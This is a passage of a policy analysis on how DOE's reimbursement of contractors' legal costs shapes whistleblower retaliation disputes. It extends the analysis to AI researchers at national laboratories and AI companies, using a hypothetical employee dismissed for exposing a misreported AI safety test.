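Unpaid legal bills, fines and fee cuts all cost a contractor money, so one formula can combine them:

Expected cost = U × (D + S) + p × P + q × F

- D is what the contractor spends on its defense, including its own lawyers' time.
- S is what it pays the employee in a settlement or an award.
- U is the share of D and S that DOE does not reimburse, from 0 to 1.
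- p is the chance of a civil penalty, and P is its size.
- q is the chance of a fee cut, and F is its size.

The formula leaves out managers' time, bad publicity and any harm to the contractor's chances of winning its next contract, which are hard to measure. The contractor also has to guess U when it decides how hard to fight, because the contracting officer makes the final decision on costs only after the case ends.

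### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, a company spends $1 million defending a retaliation claim and pays the employee $500,000, either to settle or because it lost. The table shows how much of the $1.5 million the company would bear itself, assuming DOE considers the amounts reasonable.

| How the claim ends | No reimbursement | Ordinary claim | Section 4712 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
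| Settlement, claim 60 percent likely to be valid | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Settlement, claim 30 percent likely to be valid | $1.5 million | Nothing | $1.5 million |
| Settlement, claim with almost no merit | $1.5 million | Nothing | At least $300,000 |
| Company wins and pays the employee nothing | $1 million | Nothing | At least $200,000 |
| Company loses | $1.5 million | $300,000 to $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

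The second row assumes that a 30 percent chance is more than "very little likelihood." That seems a fair reading, although the rules give no percentage. The employee chooses which law to use, so Ruth Keller's choice of form could cost her employer $1.5 million.

For the last row, suppose the company spends $700,000 before the Director of the Office of Hearings and Appeals rules against it and another $300,000 challenging the ruling in court. In an ordinary case, the 2005 law bars DOE from paying the $300,000. The contracting officer decides whether DOE reimburses the $700,000, and probably the award too, so the company could pay anything from $300,000 to the full amount. If the employee had filed under Section 4712 and won an order, the company would pay everything.

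The other two terms, the fine and the fee cut, currently add little to the company's expected cost. A 1 percent chance of a $320,000 fine, the largest DOE has proposed for retaliation, adds $3,200, and a 1 percent chance of a $5 million fee cut adds $50,000. The company would have to think that fee cut 30 percent likely for its expected cost to equal that of paying its own $1.5 million, and it is unclear whether DOE has ever cut a fee over retaliation.

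### Whether to fight or settle

A company decides whether to fight a claim by comparing the costs of settling and fighting. Suppose it could settle early for $500,000, after spending $100,000 on lawyers. If it fights to the end, it spends $1 million and has a 30 percent chance of also owing $500,000.

With no reimbursement, fighting costs the company an average of $1.15 million and settling costs $600,000, so it should settle. With an ordinary claim, settling costs it nothing, whether it settles in the first month or just before the hearing. It therefore has a financial reason to settle before the ruling but little reason to settle early. Representative DeGette complained of this pattern in 2000, when she said contractors had learned to settle just before an adverse determination.

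Under Section 4712, settling the claim with a 30 percent chance of success would cost the company the full $600,000. Fighting would cost it $200,000 if it won and $1.5 million if it lost, an average of $590,000. The two choices cost almost the same because DOE can pay most of the cost of a victory but none of the cost of settling a claim with some merit. A company that was a little more confident of winning would fight. Section 4712's stricter rules still discourage retaliation, because a contractor facing a credible claim has to spend its own money either way. But they may do less to shorten cases than critics of reimbursement hope.

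### How often employees win

The chance of an adverse determination affects almost every term in the formula. The DOE Office of Inspector General reports that it closed 43 whistleblower matters from October 2025 to March 2026, 42 of them by letter, and substantiated one allegation of retaliation. In the previous six months, it closed 79 matters, 77 by letter and two with investigative reports. At most three of the 122 matters closed over the year, or about 2.5 percent, could therefore have ended in a finding for the employee.

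These figures probably cover both contractor and federal employees, so the percentage is only a rough guide to what a contractor faces. Neither report separates the two groups, and the text introducing the figures mentions only federal employees' right to report wrongdoing without retaliation.

A closing letter also does not mean that investigators examined the facts and found no retaliation, because Section 4712 lets the Inspector General decline to investigate a complaint that is frivolous, that does not allege retaliation for a protected disclosure, or that another forum has already addressed. The Inspector General's office lost about 30 percent of its staff in 2025, and it opened only 37 matters in the months when it closed 79. It was evidently clearing a backlog, which may have lowered the rate.

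The number of complaints may be rising. The office opened 45 retaliation investigations in fiscal 2025, compared with five the year before, according to NOTUS's *Inspectors General Are Seeing More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Under Trump*. But it already had 93 whistleblower matters open in April 2025, which seems too many if it opened only five cases the previous year, so the two sets of figures probably count different things.

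Part 708 claims have also mostly failed. A list from the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals has ten decisions from May 2020 to March 2024, involving eight employees, and all ten went against the employee. The office's more recent list includes two claims that it decided after hearings in 2026, one for the employee and one for the contractor. One of the ten employees won, but this count leaves out the 18 months between the two lists and is too small to give a reliable rate.

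Some Part 708 claims never get a hearing. DOE can dismiss a complaint that is without merit on its face, according to a decision by the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals (2026). Employees have ten days to appeal a dismissal, and the office's *Whistleblower Cases* page lists three such appeals that the office granted between August 2017 and February 2018. A successful appeal only allows the claim to continue.

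All of these rates leave out settlements, which probably include many of the strongest claims, because a contractor that knows it retaliated has good reason to settle. The remaining cases are therefore likely to be weaker than average. A company's lawyers might reasonably estimate about a one-in-ten chance of losing a claim that reaches a final decision, but the company's exposure also includes the claims it will feel obliged to settle.

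### What the employee can win

Two recent cases show what employees receive when their retaliation claims succeed. Stephen Christopher was deputy project manager for TFE, a subcontractor that managed records at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, DOE's underground nuclear waste repository in New Mexico. In December 2019, he complained to the Inspector General that records were being destroyed unlawfully. On January 8, 2020, he told his managers that he had gone to the authorities. TFE put him on leave the next day and then dismissed him.

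The Inspector General did not report on his complaint until June 2026, six and a half years after he made it. In September, the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals ordered TFE to pay him $185,819 (*In the Matter of Stephen Christopher*, 2026). The total included $111,271 for lost pay and leave, $30,172 in interest and $44,376 for his lawyers. He had put his damages at about $1 million. The office awarded nothing for emotional distress because he offered little evidence of it. It also refused to reinstate him and ended his back pay in 2022, citing later misconduct unrelated to TFE.

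Section 4712 gives an inspector general 180 days to investigate and report. That deadline may be hard to enforce. HCAMag's *Court tosses bid to force EPA whistleblower report against federal contractor* reports that a court rejected one employee's attempt to make the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general issue a report. Christopher could have sued TFE after 210 days instead of waiting, but he would have needed a lawyer ready to take the case to trial.

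Addam Pack's Part 708 claim moved much faster. Pack, a safety manager for Kiewit Nuclear Solutions at the Idaho National Laboratory site, reported missing respirator records and inadequate protection against noise. Kiewit dismissed him in April 2025, citing a lack of work. He filed his claim in May and won in May 2026, after a three-day hearing. He had asked the judge to remove the managers involved from safety roles or refer them to DOE for debarment, which would bar them from federal contracts. The judge refused, saying Part 708 remedies are meant to make an employee whole, "no more and no less" (DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals, *In the Matter of Addam Pack*, 2026).

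Under this limit, an employee deciding whether to speak up cannot expect to gain financially, because she can recover at most what she lost and might not win. Suppose retaliation would cost Keller $150,000 in pay and she has a one in ten chance of winning it back. Her expected recovery is $15,000, which leaves an expected loss of $135,000 before legal fees.

Lawyers face a similar calculation. In an earlier case, the hearings office approved $136,128.75 for 432.75 hours of work by a successful employee's legal team, or about $315 an hour. A lawyer who is paid only for winning, and who wins one such case in ten, would average about $31 an hour. Lawyers choose their cases, so they should win more often than that, but the risk of low pay helps to explain why many employees have no lawyer.

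A hearing can be demanding. One at Hanford in November 2024 lasted six days, with 14 witnesses and more than 150 exhibits, according to the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals (2025). A contractor can bill DOE for its work on a hearing as it goes along, while an employee without a lawyer has to prepare alone, possibly while looking for another job.

### The manager who decides

A supervisor who wants to get rid of an employee does not pay the company's legal bills, whether or not DOE reimburses them. The company also bears any award, fine or fee cut. So the terms in the formula affect the supervisor only if the company passes them on, for example through the supervisor's bonus or job.

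Retaliation can bring a contractor immediate gains, such as avoiding expense or protecting its reputation. In Pack's case, a Kiewit safety manager had warned a colleague by email that the noise program Pack wanted would have "very significant" annual costs across all the company's construction work. The judge found that this gave Kiewit a strong motive to retaliate. In Christopher's case, the hearings office found that TFE had a strong motive to protect its reputation. Neither finding was based on legal fees.

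Reimbursement probably influences what happens after a dismissal more than it influences the decision to dismiss. A supervisor may act within days, without thinking about legal costs. Executives and company counsel, who know who is paying those costs, then decide whether to remedy the dismissal. If so, making contractors pay their own costs would shorten disputes more reliably than it would prevent them, unless companies also began to discipline managers for the expense.

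DOE can debar individuals, which excludes them from federal contracts. The Inspector General's list of case outcomes for the six months to March 2026 includes debarments for timecard fraud, conflicts of interest and grant fraud, but none for retaliation. A contractor employee who billed DOE for $83,416 of time he had not worked can be debarred for three years. The managers who cost Christopher more than that amount in wages have faced no known penalty from DOE.

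### The contracting officer's position

A contracting officer who refuses to pay a legal bill saves public money but receives none of it. To refuse, she has to build a case from information that the contractor mostly controls, then keep working every day with the company she has accused of retaliation. If she approves the bill, the employee cannot appeal, and an auditor may never look at it.

An appeals board can also overturn DOE's refusal to reimburse a contractor. DOE disallowed $6,025,069 that Washington River Protection Solutions, a Hanford contractor, had claimed for subcontractor staff whom DOE considered unqualified or overpaid. The contractor overturned the decision after a three-day trial before a federal appeals board, according to its law firm, Blank Rome. The firm deposed several DOE employees and answered 83 written questions from the government. In another Hanford case, a board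 found that DOE had improperly denied costs to Mission Support Alliance because neither the contract nor the regulations required the information DOE had demanded, PubKGroup reported. Neither case was about whistleblowers, but a contracting officer who has been through such a dispute may hesitate to refuse costs again.

DOE management disallowed none of the $49.8 million in questioned costs it decided on in the six months to September 2025, and none of the $260.6 million it decided on in the next six months. About $40 million of the first sum lacked adequate documents, so DOE may have allowed those costs because contractors later produced the paperwork.

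DOE also has a stake in how a case turns out. At a House Committee on Commerce hearing in 2000, DeGette quoted a Secretary of Energy who in 1988 had opposed fining contractors because their interests and the department's were "largely inseparable." In David Lappa's lawsuit, DOE tried to claim a joint defense with the University of California and kept DOE employees from testifying, until a federal judge ruled that the department had acted arbitrarily and ordered it to make the employees available. An official who has helped a contractor defend a case is badly placed to decide later that the contractor was in the wrong.

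Officials can also be the source of the retaliation. The Department of War Office of Inspector General found in *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services, LLC Crane, Indiana* (March 2026) that a civilian government employee had directed a contractor to remove a worker from a contract. The worker had made disclosures during a Navy investigation of that official. The case did not involve DOE, but DOE officials have similar power over the contractors at their sites. In such a case, making the contractor pay all the costs would not penalize the official who gave the order.

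### The case for reimbursement

Contractors also spend money defending themselves against claims that deserve to fail. Micheal Ramirez, a radiation technician at Los Alamos, said that the laboratory's contractor had dismissed him for reporting a poor response to two contamination incidents in January 2024. The judge believed the contaminated worker and another technician, whose accounts differed from Ramirez's. Ramirez had also been present for all of the second job without trying to stop it, and two colleagues had complained about his behavior, according to the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the Matter of Micheal Daniel Ramirez* (2026). The case took nearly 15 months from complaint to decision. It is hard to see why the contractor should have to pay its own legal costs when it was right.

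If DOE stopped reimbursing contractors' legal costs in whistleblower retaliation cases, it would probably still end up paying for some of them. A company bidding on a fixed-price contract can include the expected cost of weak claims in its bid, while a contractor under a cost-reimbursement contract would have to ask for a larger fee. A contractor that treated its employees well or resolved disputes quickly could then keep the money it didn't spend on legal costs. But contractors might also settle weak claims to save money, or avoid hiring people who seem likely to complain.

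Contractors also take on dangerous public work, but that is a reason to cover accidents, not dismissals.

The low success rate may mean that most claims are weak, that employees without lawyers present good claims badly, or that contractors settle the good ones. An independent review of the facts in a sample of closed cases would help distinguish between these explanations, but neither GAO nor the Inspector General has published one.

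The central claim, that reimbursement prolongs litigation and encourages retaliation, also remains untested at DOE. POGO argued that weak oversight "may encourage" contractors to fight endless and baseless legal battles, but it described individual cases and made no comparison. GAO and the Inspector General examined whether DOE paid and whether it checked, but not how payment changed contractors' behavior. Christopher's case may count against the claim. TFE's president said the project's staff worked under a fixed-price contract. If DOE was not covering the company's legal costs either, TFE dismissed two whistleblowers, Christopher and his supervisor, without the protection that critics blame.

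DOE could test the claim by comparing how long cases last under Section 4712, where contractors generally pay their own legal costs until the case ends, with how long they last under Part 708. The comparison would be imperfect because employees choose their route, but DOE could also compare ordinary claims from before and after it tightened its instructions in August 2016.

### Proposed remedies

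**DOE could pay nothing until the case ends**, which is already the general rule for Section 4712 claims. For an ordinary claim, if DOE later repaid everything, the contractor would lose only interest, about $50,000 a year on $1 million at 5 percent. The main benefit is that DOE would decide whether to reimburse the contractor before paying out any money. The main drawback is that a small subcontractor without much cash might have to settle a weak claim.

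DOE has tried something similar. In 2000, the Hanford and Savannah River contracts required contractors to return any advance payments after an adverse determination, according to Tom Carpenter of the Government Accountability Project. DOE proposed limits on reimbursement in 1995, 1998 and 1999 but did not complete them. According to an internal memo that the committee's chairman read out at the hearing, the reason was that "there is no one championing movement on this rule."

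DOE could make contractors pay a share of every legal bill by extending the 80 percent limit to ordinary claims. In the example, the company would pay at least $300,000 for a weak claim that now costs it nothing, and it would pay part of the cost of every extra hour its lawyers worked. DOE would need to apply the same percentage to settlements as to victories, or contractors would have another reason to fight claims instead of settling them.

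DOE could pay for an employee's lawyer as well as the contractor's. The Inspector General opened 70 whistleblower matters in the year to March 2026. Paying $44,376 for each, the amount Christopher's lawyers received, would cost about $3.1 million, less than DOE had repaid URS and Bechtel by June 2014 for their disputes with Tamosaitis and Busche. This estimate is rough because some of the 70 matters may involve federal employees and a full hearing costs more. Public funding would attract weak claims, so DOE might pay only after an investigator had found some support for the complaint.

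Hanford Challenge has asked Congress for punitive damages. These would give employees a chance of winning more than they lost, which would make their cases more attractive to lawyers. The damages would have to be very large to deter companies. If one claim in ten succeeds, a company would have to face $15 million in damages for its expected loss to match the $1.5 million in the example.

Employees can already get a jury trial under Section 4712, but a jury doesn't guarantee success. The man who tried to force the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general to report had already lost a discrimination and retaliation case against his former employer, with a jury deciding part of it.

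Carpenter wanted Congress to let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Labor Department's safety agency regulate DOE's sites. An agency that did not depend on contractors to finish its projects would have less reason to avoid penalizing them, so penalties would probably become more likely. Congress would have to change the law, and the new regulators would need to learn how some unusual and highly classified facilities work.

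Contractors must already keep the costs of each whistleblower case separate, and DOE's site lawyers report legal costs to headquarters every quarter, so DOE could publish how much it had paid each contractor, how much it had refused to pay and how each case had ended, without naming the employees. This would be the cheapest of the changes and the easiest to reverse. It would not directly change any term in the formula, but contracting officers would have to approve bills knowing that Congress could see them, and researchers would have the figures to test whether reimbursement prolongs disputes.

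## How the same incentives would act on AI staff who object

DOE's laboratories now do a lot of AI research, and many of the researchers work for the contractors that run the laboratories. If one of them objects and loses her job, the payment rules in Ruth Keller's case would also apply to hers. A researcher at an AI company that works with DOE could be in a very different position, depending on the kind of agreement the company signed.

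### Who does the AI work

In November 2025, President Trump created the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led program to speed up scientific research with AI. In its first year it started 297 projects at 369 institutions, according to DOE's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Idaho National Laboratory leads a group of 32 partners that will apply AI to nuclear plants, from design and licensing to operation. Brookhaven National Laboratory leads a project to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours. DOE also brought a new AI supercomputer, Lux, online at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in less than a year.

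Some of the work is closer to what the leading AI companies do. In December 2025, DOE asked industry and researchers how it could use the laboratories' data to develop "self-improving AI models for science and engineering" (*Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2025). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads a Genesis project on autonomous laboratories for designing biological systems, ExecutiveGov reports.

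Most of the laboratories' AI staff are contractor employees. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI as an instrument of national power, carries a notice that its author works for National Technology & Engineering Solutions of Sandia, the Honeywell subsidiary that runs Sandia National Laboratories for NNSA. If a researcher filed a retaliation claim after being dismissed, the company could ask NNSA to pay its legal costs.

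The AI companies have looser ties to DOE. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI describes its memorandum with DOE as a framework for sharing information, with follow-on agreements to come as projects take shape. OpenAI had already installed its models at some of the laboratories. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said of these partnerships, "let's make a business deal that works for industry and government," according to GovCIO Media (2026).

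So far the companies appear to be giving DOE more than they receive through the mission. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits by October 2026. DOE put the figure at $2.5 billion in November. That is more than eight times the $293 million DOE offered in its main call for research proposals in March, though the companies' figure probably reflects their own prices.

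### Proposals for a national AI laboratory

Some people want the government to go further. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them. The Genesis Mission does neither, and The Hamiltonian Journal describes it as a scientific platform for government laboratories, with no mechanism for bringing in the scale of private industry.

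The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* makes the more modest proposal that the Commerce Department sponsor a contractor-run research center to test AI models and advise on standards and export controls. A small version would have dozens of researchers and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has a staff of about 700 and a budget of about $130 million.

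The proposal also makes a good case for the laboratory model in general. New PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. A contractor can pay closer to those rates than a federal agency can, and it can offer researchers the freedom to publish and to work on problems that a company might not fund. The proposal mentions drawbacks of such centers, including DOE micromanagement, poorly explained contract renewals and mission creep, but not retaliation.

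A laboratory under the Commerce Department would not automatically have DOE's incentives, because Part 708 and the DEAR are DOE rules and would not apply to it. Section 4712 would still protect its employees, and its contractor would face the stricter cost terms that come with that law. Copying the laboratory model without DOE's rules might therefore leave staff with fewer places to take a claim, but also leave their employer with less public money for its defense.

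The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government ownership on principle. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers nationalization very unlikely because of its cost, the legal challenges and the government's lack of capacity. It favors a partnership that lets the companies profit. If that prediction is right, a future national project would probably work through contracts with AI companies, whose terms would matter more than DOE's rules for laboratories.

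### Who would pay under each kind of agreement

If a laboratory's operating contractor employs the AI staff, the existing rules apply. DOE can pay for the defense of an ordinary claim from the start, but the contractor normally has to pay for a Section 4712 defense itself until the case ends. DOE can refuse to cover the costs or reduce the contractor's fee, but a nonprofit that earns a small fee has less to lose from a fee cut than a weapons contractor does.

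Most of the same rules would apply to an AI company with its own cost-reimbursement contract if the contract exceeded $5 million, the threshold in DOE's provision on whistleblower costs. But the company's employees might not be able to use Part 708, which covers contracts for work directly related to activities at sites that DOE owns or leases. An engineer who trained a model for DOE in a San Francisco office, for example, might not qualify.

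Such a company might also spread its legal costs across all its business. If DOE accounted for a tenth of that business, it would pay about a tenth of the costs. URS would have recovered the cost of the Senate's Hanford inquiry in this way. A laboratory operator that works only for DOE has no other customer to share its legal costs.

Under a fixed-price or commercial agreement, the company pays its own lawyers, because DOE pays the agreed price whatever the company spends. No contracting officer reviews its settlements, and there is usually no separate fee to cut. Under a cooperative agreement, DOE may pay a share of the company's actual costs, in which case officials again have to decide which costs are allowable.

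The table applies these rules to a hypothetical claim that costs $1 million to defend and $500,000 to settle, and has a 30 percent chance of being valid.

| | Laboratory operator | AI company, cost-reimbursement contract | AI company, fixed-price or commercial agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's cost if the employee uses Part 708 | Nothing | Nothing if it charges the contract directly; $1.35 million if DOE bears a tenth | Part 708 may not apply |
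| Employer's cost if the employee uses Section 4712 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| DOE's main sanctions | Disallowing costs, cutting the fee, fines for nuclear or worker safety violations | Disallowing costs, cutting the fee if the contract allows it, fines if the work falls under DOE safety rules | Ending the agreement or barring the company from federal contracts |

Many Genesis agreements may give employees even less protection than the last column suggests. Section 4712 covers employees of a "contractor, subcontractor, grantee, subgrantee, or personal services contractor," according to PolicyRisk's *Title 41, §4712*. A company that signs a memorandum and donates computing credits may be none of these. If it punished an employee for warning DOE about a model, it would pay its own lawyers, but DOE might have no remedy except to end the collaboration. This is an inference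 from the statute's wording. A company that also sells services to DOE would be a contractor for that work.

DOE therefore has the most leverage over the employers whose lawyers it pays. Moving AI work from laboratories to commercial agreements would end those payments, but it would also remove the contracting officer's power to refuse costs or cut the contractor's fee.

### An employee who reports a misrepresented test

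Martin Doyle, another hypothetical employee, evaluates AI models for the contractor that runs a DOE laboratory. One model helps biologists plan experiments. The laboratory has told DOE that the model refused all 400 dangerous requests in a safety test. Doyle finds that his team sent 430 requests and left out the 30 that the model answered. He tells his manager, then the DOE official who oversees the project. Two months later the contractor dismisses him, citing a change in research priorities.

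Both of Doyle's reports probably count as protected disclosures under Part 708. He could argue that he revealed a substantial and specific danger to public health, but the contractor might reply that 30 bad answers in a test had not endangered anyone in particular. The laboratory's false report to DOE gives him a stronger argument, because it may amount to fraud or gross mismanagement and he can point to the test records. His claim would be much weaker if the laboratory had reported the results honestly and he had merely thought the test too easy.

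Doyle's choice between Part 708 and Section 4712 would affect his employer's costs, as Keller's choice affected her employer's. Either way, the officials deciding whether DOE should pay those costs might be reluctant to find that he was right, because DOE would have accepted the false result and perhaps repeated it to the White House or Congress. A contracting officer who refused to pay because the contractor had probably punished Doyle for exposing the result would draw attention to her own department's mistake.

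DOE probably could not fine the contractor. Its fines enforce nuclear safety and worker safety rules, neither of which governs how a laboratory tests an AI model for biologists. This is an inference from the scope of the rules, since there is no known DOE case of this kind. The answer could be different if Doyle had warned that a model controlling laboratory equipment might injure a technician, which is a worker safety concern. A warning about a model that helped to operate a DOE nuclear facility could fall under the nuclear safety rules.

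A false test result would probably not trigger the clause that lets DOE cut a contractor's fee for safety failures either, unless the test was part of the laboratory's safety management system. DOE could still lower the contractor's performance score. In the previous section's formula, the chance of a fine would be close to zero and the chance of a fee cut would depend on one official's judgment. Almost all of the contractor's expected cost would therefore come from legal bills, which DOE might pay.

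### What new whistleblower laws would change

Congress is considering a bill specifically for AI employees, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025. Its stated purpose in the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is to prohibit discrimination against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations. An employee who proved retaliation could get the job back with double the back pay owed, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which still listed the bill in committee in June 2026. Twenty-two groups sent a letter supporting the bill to the chairman of the health, education, labor and pensions committee, which has to act on the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

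In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act includes its own whistleblower protections. Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these proposals, and bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

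Sayidali and colleagues prefer Grassley's bill because it would protect a warning about a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken a law. Many private employees lack that protection now, but laboratory staff already have it, because Part 708 and Section 4712 cover the same kind of danger to public health or safety. For someone like Doyle, the bill would mainly add the doubled back pay, which might make it easier to find a lawyer, and protection for warnings about national security.

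The Department of Energy (DOE) could also end up paying contractors to fight claims under a new law. Its provision on whistleblower costs, DEAR 931.205-47(h), covers any suit in federal or state court over retaliation for activity that a federal or state statute protects, no matter when the statute was passed. If Doyle sued under a new AI law, the contractor could ask DOE to reimburse its defense on the same terms as ordinary claims, without the 80 percent limit. This is an inference, and Congress could prevent such reimbursement by adding a clause on defense costs.

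The result would be less clear if a new law required employees to take complaints to a federal agency before suing. The provision lists the agency procedures it covers, including Part 708 and certain existing Labor Department procedures. A new procedure for AI complaints might not be on the list, and DOE would then have to apply the general cost rules during the agency stage.

It is also unclear whether the 2005 law, which bars DOE from paying legal fees a contractor incurs after losing, would apply. That law covers court judgments about disclosures protected by the Energy Reorganization Act, the federal civil service whistleblower law or comparable state laws. A contractor that lost under a new federal AI law could argue that the bar did not apply. Doyle's lawyer could reply that the civil service law also protects warnings about dangers to public health and safety. Congress could settle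 the question with a one-sentence provision.

Congress has attempted something similar before. *Public Law 114–261* (2016), which made Section 4712 permanent, also added reprisal cases to an existing limit on reimbursement for the cost of legal proceedings. The relevant section is headed "Prohibition on reimbursement for legal fees accrued in defense against reprisal claims," and the House of Representatives' *Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act*, a report on the companion bill, also described the change as a prohibition. However, a contractor that wins a Section 4712 case can still recover up to 80 percent of its legal costs. That limit is tighter than the one on ordinary claims, and it exists because Congress dealt with legal costs and employee rights in the same law.

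Lawmakers are also close to expanding Section 4712. In April 2026 the Senate passed S. 874 (Congressional Record, 2026), which would protect employees who refuse an order that would make them break a law or rule related to a federal contract. It would also let agency heads propose discipline for federal officials who ask a contractor to retaliate, and extend Section 4712 to intelligence agencies' contractors, which matters for classified AI work. The bill has no clause on defense costs, but because it would amend Section 4712, the stricter cost terms should cover the new claims too.

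The Senate passed a successor, S. 4631, on May 21, according to BillTrack50's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026). Its summary does not mention intelligence agencies, so the Senate may have dropped that part. The House debated the successor on November 30 and approved it by voice vote, but Representative Glenn Grothman, who had brought up the bill, objected that too few members were present. The House postponed the final vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

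According to Sayidali and colleagues, California's SB 53 protects safety disclosures only if the risk is "catastrophic," meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Doyle might not be able to show that a single biology model poses such a risk, and the law mainly concerns companies that develop the largest models. SB 53 also would not determine who pays the contractor's lawyers, because a state cannot decide which costs the federal government reimburses under its own contracts. If a laboratory employee did sue under SB 53, DOE's cost provision would cover the suit because the provision includes state statutes.

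SB 53 may not last in its present form. The Great American AI Act would freeze state AI development laws for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The bill's final wording would determine whether the freeze covers SB 53's whistleblower protections.

### How well the comparison holds

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. But comparing nuclear and AI staff at DOE laboratories hardly requires an analogy. The same contractors employ both under the same contracts, and DOE's cost rules do not distinguish between an engineer who tests valves and one who tests AI models.

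The conditions that weakened DOE's response at Hanford could also arise in AI work. DOE needed the waste treatment plant, and only a few companies could build it. DOE now needs its laboratories and their partners to carry out a program that the president's order calls "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." An official who cut a laboratory's fee over Doyle's dismissal could delay a project that her superiors had promised to the White House.

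Secrecy would also make it harder for AI staff to object. An employee who improperly reveals classified information cannot use Part 708, and Section 4712 does not authorize such disclosures either. A misrepresented test could do serious harm in the AI work most likely to be secret, such as models for weapons design. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* points out that closer ties between AI companies and the laboratories make the theft of intellectual property more damaging. That gives DOE and the companies a legitimate reason to restrict what employees can say, but a contractor could use the same restrictions to hide a bad test.

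The comparison is much weaker for AI companies. They sell to businesses and the public, so DOE is one customer among many and would pay little or none of their legal costs. An AI company could also respond to a fee cut by moving its engineers to another project, while a contractor that runs a single laboratory for DOE has nowhere else to take that work. DOE's payments and threats would therefore have less influence on an AI company.

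AI companies can also use equity and non-disparagement agreements to keep employees quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Laboratory staff generally have no equity to lose, and no agreement can waive their rights under Section 4712. In this respect a researcher may be safer at a laboratory than at an AI company, even if DOE pays the laboratory's lawyers.

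AI staff can also find new jobs more easily than a radiation technician in a small town can. This makes dismissal less frightening but lowers the value of a claim, because remedies under Part 708 only restore what the employee lost. If Doyle earned $240,000 a year and found an equally well-paid job after two months, he would have lost about $40,000 in pay, and few lawyers would take a contested case for a share of that. The contractor would probably never have to explain the dismissal at a hearing. Researchers who can leave may do so, and DOE would lose the people best placed to warn it.

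The evidence from DOE is also limited. Most of the documented cases come from weapons plants and cleanup sites and predate the changes DOE made in 2016. No one has shown that reimbursement caused the retaliation in these cases, and companies that pay their own lawyers are accused of retaliation too. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Ending reimbursement would not make a dispute like this easier to resolve.

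The DOE cases are better evidence of how officials respond to retaliation than of how often AI employers would retaliate. They suggest that officials who depend on a contractor are slow to question its bills and rarely use the sanctions they have, a pattern that isn't specific to nuclear work.

### Contract terms that would change the result

DOE or another agency could avoid many of these problems when it writes a contract for AI work. Each term in the table addresses a failure at DOE.

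| Term in the AI contract | What happened at DOE |
|---|---|
| The agency pays no defense costs until it has decided that they are allowable | DOE repaid URS and Bechtel $3.5 million for disputes with Walter Tamosaitis and Donna Busche while both lawsuits were pending |
| The contracting officer records a decision on each settlement before the agency pays for it | Auditors found no documented review for 36 of 46 settlements |
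| The limits on reimbursement are the same whichever law the employee uses | In 2016, DOE could pay to settle a strong Part 708 claim but not the same claim under the Section 4712 pilot |
| Misreporting a safety test, or punishing someone for exposing it, leads to a minimum fee cut | Contracting officers at three major sites generally did not penalize contractors over chilled work environments |
| The contractor gives the Inspector General its files on a disputed dismissal, with privilege agreed in advance | Bechtel and URS withheld 4,540 documents in the Busche inquiry |
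| The contractor pays for any lawsuit if it removes a named safety official without the agency's approval | URS dismissed Busche, whom the contract listed as key personnel, and DOE had not approved it |
| The Section 4712 clause is in the contract and its subcontracts from the first day | Six contractors with more than 8,000 employees still lacked the pilot in 2016 |
| The agency publishes the legal costs and outcome of each case | DOE told Congress it had not paid for Kaiser-Hill's defense in the Mark Graf case, then found that it had paid over $200,000 |

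An agency that leaves protections for AI staff to a later contract modification may wait years for them, because a contract can last for decades. GAO criticized DOE's slow progress in adding the Section 4712 pilot to existing contracts, and five months later Congress reused the pilot's undefined phrases, "best efforts" and "major modification," in Public Law 114–261.

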